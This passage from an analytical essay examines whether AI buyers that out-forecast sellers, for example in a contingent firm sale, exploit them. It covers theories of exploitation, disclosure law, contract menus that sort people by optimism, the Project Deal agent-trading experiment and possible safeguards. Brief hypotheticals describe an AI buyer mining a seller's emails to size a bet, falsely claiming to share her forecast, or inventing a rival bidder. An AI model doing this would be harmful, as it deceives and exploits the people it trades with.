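Establishing whether the system knows that its forecast is better is harder than the table suggests. A good average on a benchmark doesn't show that it is right about this regulator and this product. The seller has spent years with the product, and her confidence is evidence too. Suppose the system thinks there is a 70% chance that its own figure is right and a 30% chance that hers is. Its estimate is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 45%, which gives the seller an expected gain of $3.5 million under contract B. The system could honestly believe that contract B would benefit both sides,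 although the seller would still do better under contract A.

Whether she would refuse B if she were informed also depends on her alternative. If B is the only offer, she should accept it whenever she thinks the chance of approval is above one-third. If she can have A instead, she should choose B only if she thinks the chance is above one-half.

### When a gain is unfair

Exploiting someone, in the sense that interests most philosophers, means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence, so using superior skill is not enough. The victim also doesn't have to end up worse off. Someone who charges a hiker dying of thirst in the desert $1,000 for water saves the hiker's life but still seems to act wrongly. Adding a $10 million bet to contract A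 would be similar, because the seller would gain $1 million on average and the buyer $9 million.

But an unequal split can't be the whole explanation. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the value the water sale creates.

Alan Wertheimer instead asks what price a competitive market would set if neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. If everyone knew that the chance of approval was 30%, the firm would be worth $34 million to the seller and $44 million to the buyer. Under contract B the buyer expects to pay 0.3 × 110 = $33 million, which is less than the firm is worth to the seller. Under contract A the expected payment is 15 + 0.3 × 80 = $39 million, halfway between the two values. But if several equally capable buyers were competing, they would bid the price up towards $44 million, which would make even contract A's price look low.

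In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at a high price in a town near famine if that was the going rate there, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. An AI buyer that quotes every seller the same terms is more like the corn merchant, while one that studies a seller's emails to find out how overconfident she is, and sizes the bet to match, is more like the anchor seller.

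Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer's test ignores how well off the two parties are apart from the deal, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds it too conservative. The test may also demand too much. According to the encyclopedia, deception is unfair but unequal information isn't always, since universities charge for information their students lack.

Robert Goodin defines exploitation as playing for advantage when one ought to be protecting a vulnerable person, whatever made that person vulnerable. Whether this covers the firm's seller depends on her circumstances. An experienced owner with lawyers and a banker has agreed to play for advantage, but someone who must sell by Friday to pay for medical treatment has not. Nor has a consumer who clicks on an offer from a system that has analyzed data on millions of people. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploitation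 requires domination, in which one party uses its power over another to enrich itself. A better forecast alone doesn't give the AI buyer power over the seller, because she can keep her firm.

For Benjamin Ferguson, exploitation also requires that the person who gains unfairly believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. He argues that unfair trades are very common but that usually nobody can tell which side got too much, so nobody is to blame. Software could change this. If a company's system records a forecast of 30% and then signs contract B with someone who has just explained why she thinks 80%, the company has a record of who was likely to lose. It couldn't easily excuse itself by saying no employee had read the forecast, since Ferguson's condition also covers negligence.

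The strictest defence of the buyer is the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if someone has the right to walk away, a deal that is consensual, benefits both sides and harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal. The buyer had no duty to buy the firm, so by this claim a sale with a $10 million bet, which leaves the seller $1 million better off on average, can't be worse than no sale. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists doubt the claim. Even if it is true, it covers contract B only if "benefits both sides" means that both expect to benefit. Economists have had the same dispute over whose beliefs should count in judging whether a bet makes people better off.

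Consent may matter more than how the gains are split. *Exploitation's grounding problem* argues that people give morally valid consent in many standard examples of exploitation, and that if such consent makes a transaction permissible, those transactions aren't wrong. The seller consents to contract B knowing all its terms and payments. She is mistaken only about the odds, as someone is in almost every bet. But her consent would be much weaker if the system told her that it also expected approval, or invented a rival bidder to hurry her.

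### Information that someone paid for

In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended letting parties to a contract keep some information to themselves. He distinguished information that people acquire deliberately, at a cost, from information they come across by chance. If a mining company had to tell landowners what its surveys had found before buying their land, it would have little reason to survey, and people would find fewer minerals. But requiring homeowners to tell buyers about termites they happen to know of wouldn't reduce the supply of such knowledge by much.

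An AI forecast doesn't fit either case neatly. A developer may spend a lot of money building the system, but each additional forecast costs very little. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes and drew on 212 sources. A duty to disclose one such forecast would hardly stop companies from producing them, but a duty to disclose all of them might, because developers have to recover their costs.

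Kronman's argument is also stronger for information that people can put to use, such as the mining company's survey, which leads to a mine. A forecast that the regulator will probably reject a product mostly moves money from the seller to the buyer, since everyone will learn the decision anyway. The forecast would be more valuable if it showed that another clinical trial could fix the weakness in the application. The buyer could then profit by buying the firm and running the trial, without betting against the seller.

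### Contracts that sort people by optimism

The AI buyer doesn't have to know which sellers are overconfident. It can offer every seller a choice between contracts A and B. A seller who thinks the chance of approval is 30% will choose A, and the buyer will gain $5 million. One who thinks it is 80% will choose B, and the buyer will gain $11 million on average.

A menu like this can also identify sellers with good private information, as earnouts sometimes do. If the firms whose sellers choose B win approval 80% of the time, the buyer will lose $4 million on each. A company with many past deals can check whether B tends to attract informed sellers or merely overconfident ones. If it finds that they are merely overconfident and keeps offering B, it is knowingly profiting from their overconfidence, even if it can't identify any one seller's mistake.

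Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, study menus for customers who differ in how well they predict their own behaviour. In their example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6. After that first game, the same visitor would pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers two options:

- $6 per game
- the first game free, and ten more for $49.99.

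A visitor who foresees the temptation chooses the first option, which removes the temptation because another game would cost $6 and be worth only $5. A naive visitor takes the free game, expecting to stop after one, but ends up paying $49.99 for an outing that seemed worth $6 beforehand.

By signing the contract, the naive visitor unknowingly makes a bet with the casino about how much the visitor will play. The visitor thinks the casino is giving away a game, while the casino expects to sell ten more. Eliaz and Spiegler call such contracts exploitative because the customer ends up paying more than they were willing to pay at the start. In the most profitable menu of contracts, the casino earns more from more naive customers, while relatively sophisticated customers get a contract that holds them to their original plan. The calculation would be the same if the customer were right and the casino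 wrong. Eliaz and Spiegler assume the casino is right because they think a firm with many marketing experts often understands customers' changing tastes better than some of them do. That assumption would be stronger if the firm used an AI system that had observed millions of customers.

The same method can sort workers. In Eliaz and Spiegler's *Speculative Contracts* (2005), an employer offers a fixed wage or a share of profits, and optimistic workers choose the share. Profit-sharing here is a bet on the company, whereas economists usually explain it as a way to motivate people. Eliaz and Spiegler's *Consumer optimism and price discrimination* (2008) finds similar menus when a monopolist's customers overestimate how much they will gain from trading with it.

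Competition doesn't necessarily get rid of these contracts. In *Selling to Overconfident Consumers*, Grubb models customers who are too sure how much of a service they will use. Even under perfect competition, firms offer them plans with some free units and a charge for each additional one, as mobile-phone companies once did. In the model, overconfidence always reduces the total value created, but it can leave customers better off and lower a monopolist's profits. Regulators would therefore have to work out who gains from a particular plan.

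### Losing without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in a Slack channel for a week. Each agent had $100 and could not consult its owner. The employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

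The researchers ran the market three more times in parallel. In two of the four runs, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

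The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred Haiku's. That sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, but the fairness ratings show no sign of one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its results, so people with a weaker model couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions.

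These agents were bargaining over ordinary goods, so the experiment measures bargaining skill and is only weak evidence about forecasting. A seller who got $38 for a bike instead of $65 still preferred the money to the bike. Contract B is worse, because the seller loses on average compared with not selling. Her loss may also be harder to detect. A bike's seller can look up what similar bikes cost, but if the regulator rejects the product, the firm's seller can't tell whether she was unlucky or overconfident. People who don't notice a loss won't complain about it, so a safeguard that relies on complaints would miss many of these cases.

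### What would protect the seller

A free choice between contracts A and B wouldn't help the seller, because she estimates 80% and so prefers B. A safeguard has to change that estimate or limit what she can lose by relying on it.

**Disclosing the forecast.** The AI buyer could tell her that it puts the chance of approval at 30%, and explain why. If she believes it, she will turn down B and accept A. But a buyer always gains from making a firm look worse, so she has good reason to doubt the forecast. An honest forecast also reveals that the buyer would pay up to $44 million, which gives the buyer a reason to understate the chance of approval. The company could make disclosure more credible by giving its forecast to a third party before the talks begin and publishing the system's record on similar questions. The record might be more useful to her than the forecast, since she could use it to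 judge how much weight to give the forecast.

The seller could instead get a forecast from an equally good system that works for her. This avoids the conflict of interest and lets the buyer keep its own research private, as Kronman would want. It may also be cheap. Alexander tried the question about colds on a second company's system and got 8.8%, close to the first system's 7%. If two good advisers both come close to 30%, the parties have little left to bet on and can concentrate on the sale.

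Equal access to advice doesn't guarantee equal quality. The gap between Metaculus's ten best bots and all 274 shows how much a person could lose by picking an average one. In Project Deal's mixed runs, Haiku's users also had their own agents. The market for advice may not supply everything a customer could use, either. *Selling Information for Bilateral Trade* (Evans and Park, 2026) studies firms that sell information to a buyer about a good's value. Competing firms would sell full information, while a monopolist would supply only part of it. Yet partial information often produces more total value, because it changes the price that the good's seller sets. So giving one side more information doesn't always improve a trade. That side may also not believe the information, as when an owner who has worked on a product for ten years ignores an $8 forecast.

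A cap on the stake protects the seller even if she never changes her mind. If the parties can add at most $5 million of betting to contract A, she can't lose money, whatever the regulator decides. With a cap of $12.5 million, she could lose $7.5 million but would break even on average at the true odds.

The cap has to apply to the bet, not to the whole contingent payment. Suppose a regulator prohibited any payment on approval above $50 million. The seller, who puts the chance of approval at 80%, would want at least $34 million up front, while the buyer, who puts it at 30%, would pay no more than $29 million. The rule would therefore block contract A, the safest deal available, along with contract B. To separate the bet from the rest of the price, someone has to know what the firm is worth to each side after an approval and after a rejection, and both sides have reasons to hide those values.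 A limit on the share of their wealth that a person can lose would be easier to enforce, but it would suit consumers better than company sales, where the firm may be most of what the seller owns.

**Voiding ill-judged deals.** Forethought suggests that an AI arbitrator could cancel ill-judged deals, but the grounds for cancelling must not depend on who lost. If the seller could cancel contract B whenever the regulator rejected the product, the buyer would lose $10 million after an approval and gain nothing after a rejection, so it would never sign.

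A better clause would void the deal if it was unreasonable given what people could have known when they signed. Both sides gain from contract B on average if the chance of approval is between one-third and two-thirds. The parties could agree to void the deal if the arbitrator finds that the chance was outside that range, based on the evidence available at signing. If the arbitrator found a 30% chance, the seller would get her firm back.

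Once the regulator has rejected the product, however, an estimate of 80% will look foolish even if it was reasonable at the time. The parties could reduce this hindsight bias by storing the evidence when they sign and using a model whose training data ends before the decision. The Financial Times took a similar precaution when it tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions, according to Good Judgment. The arbitrator could still be wrong, and an error of a few percentage points would matter because 30% is close to the cutoff. Asking the arbitrator for its estimate before signing, when the seller could still choose contract A, would be simpler.
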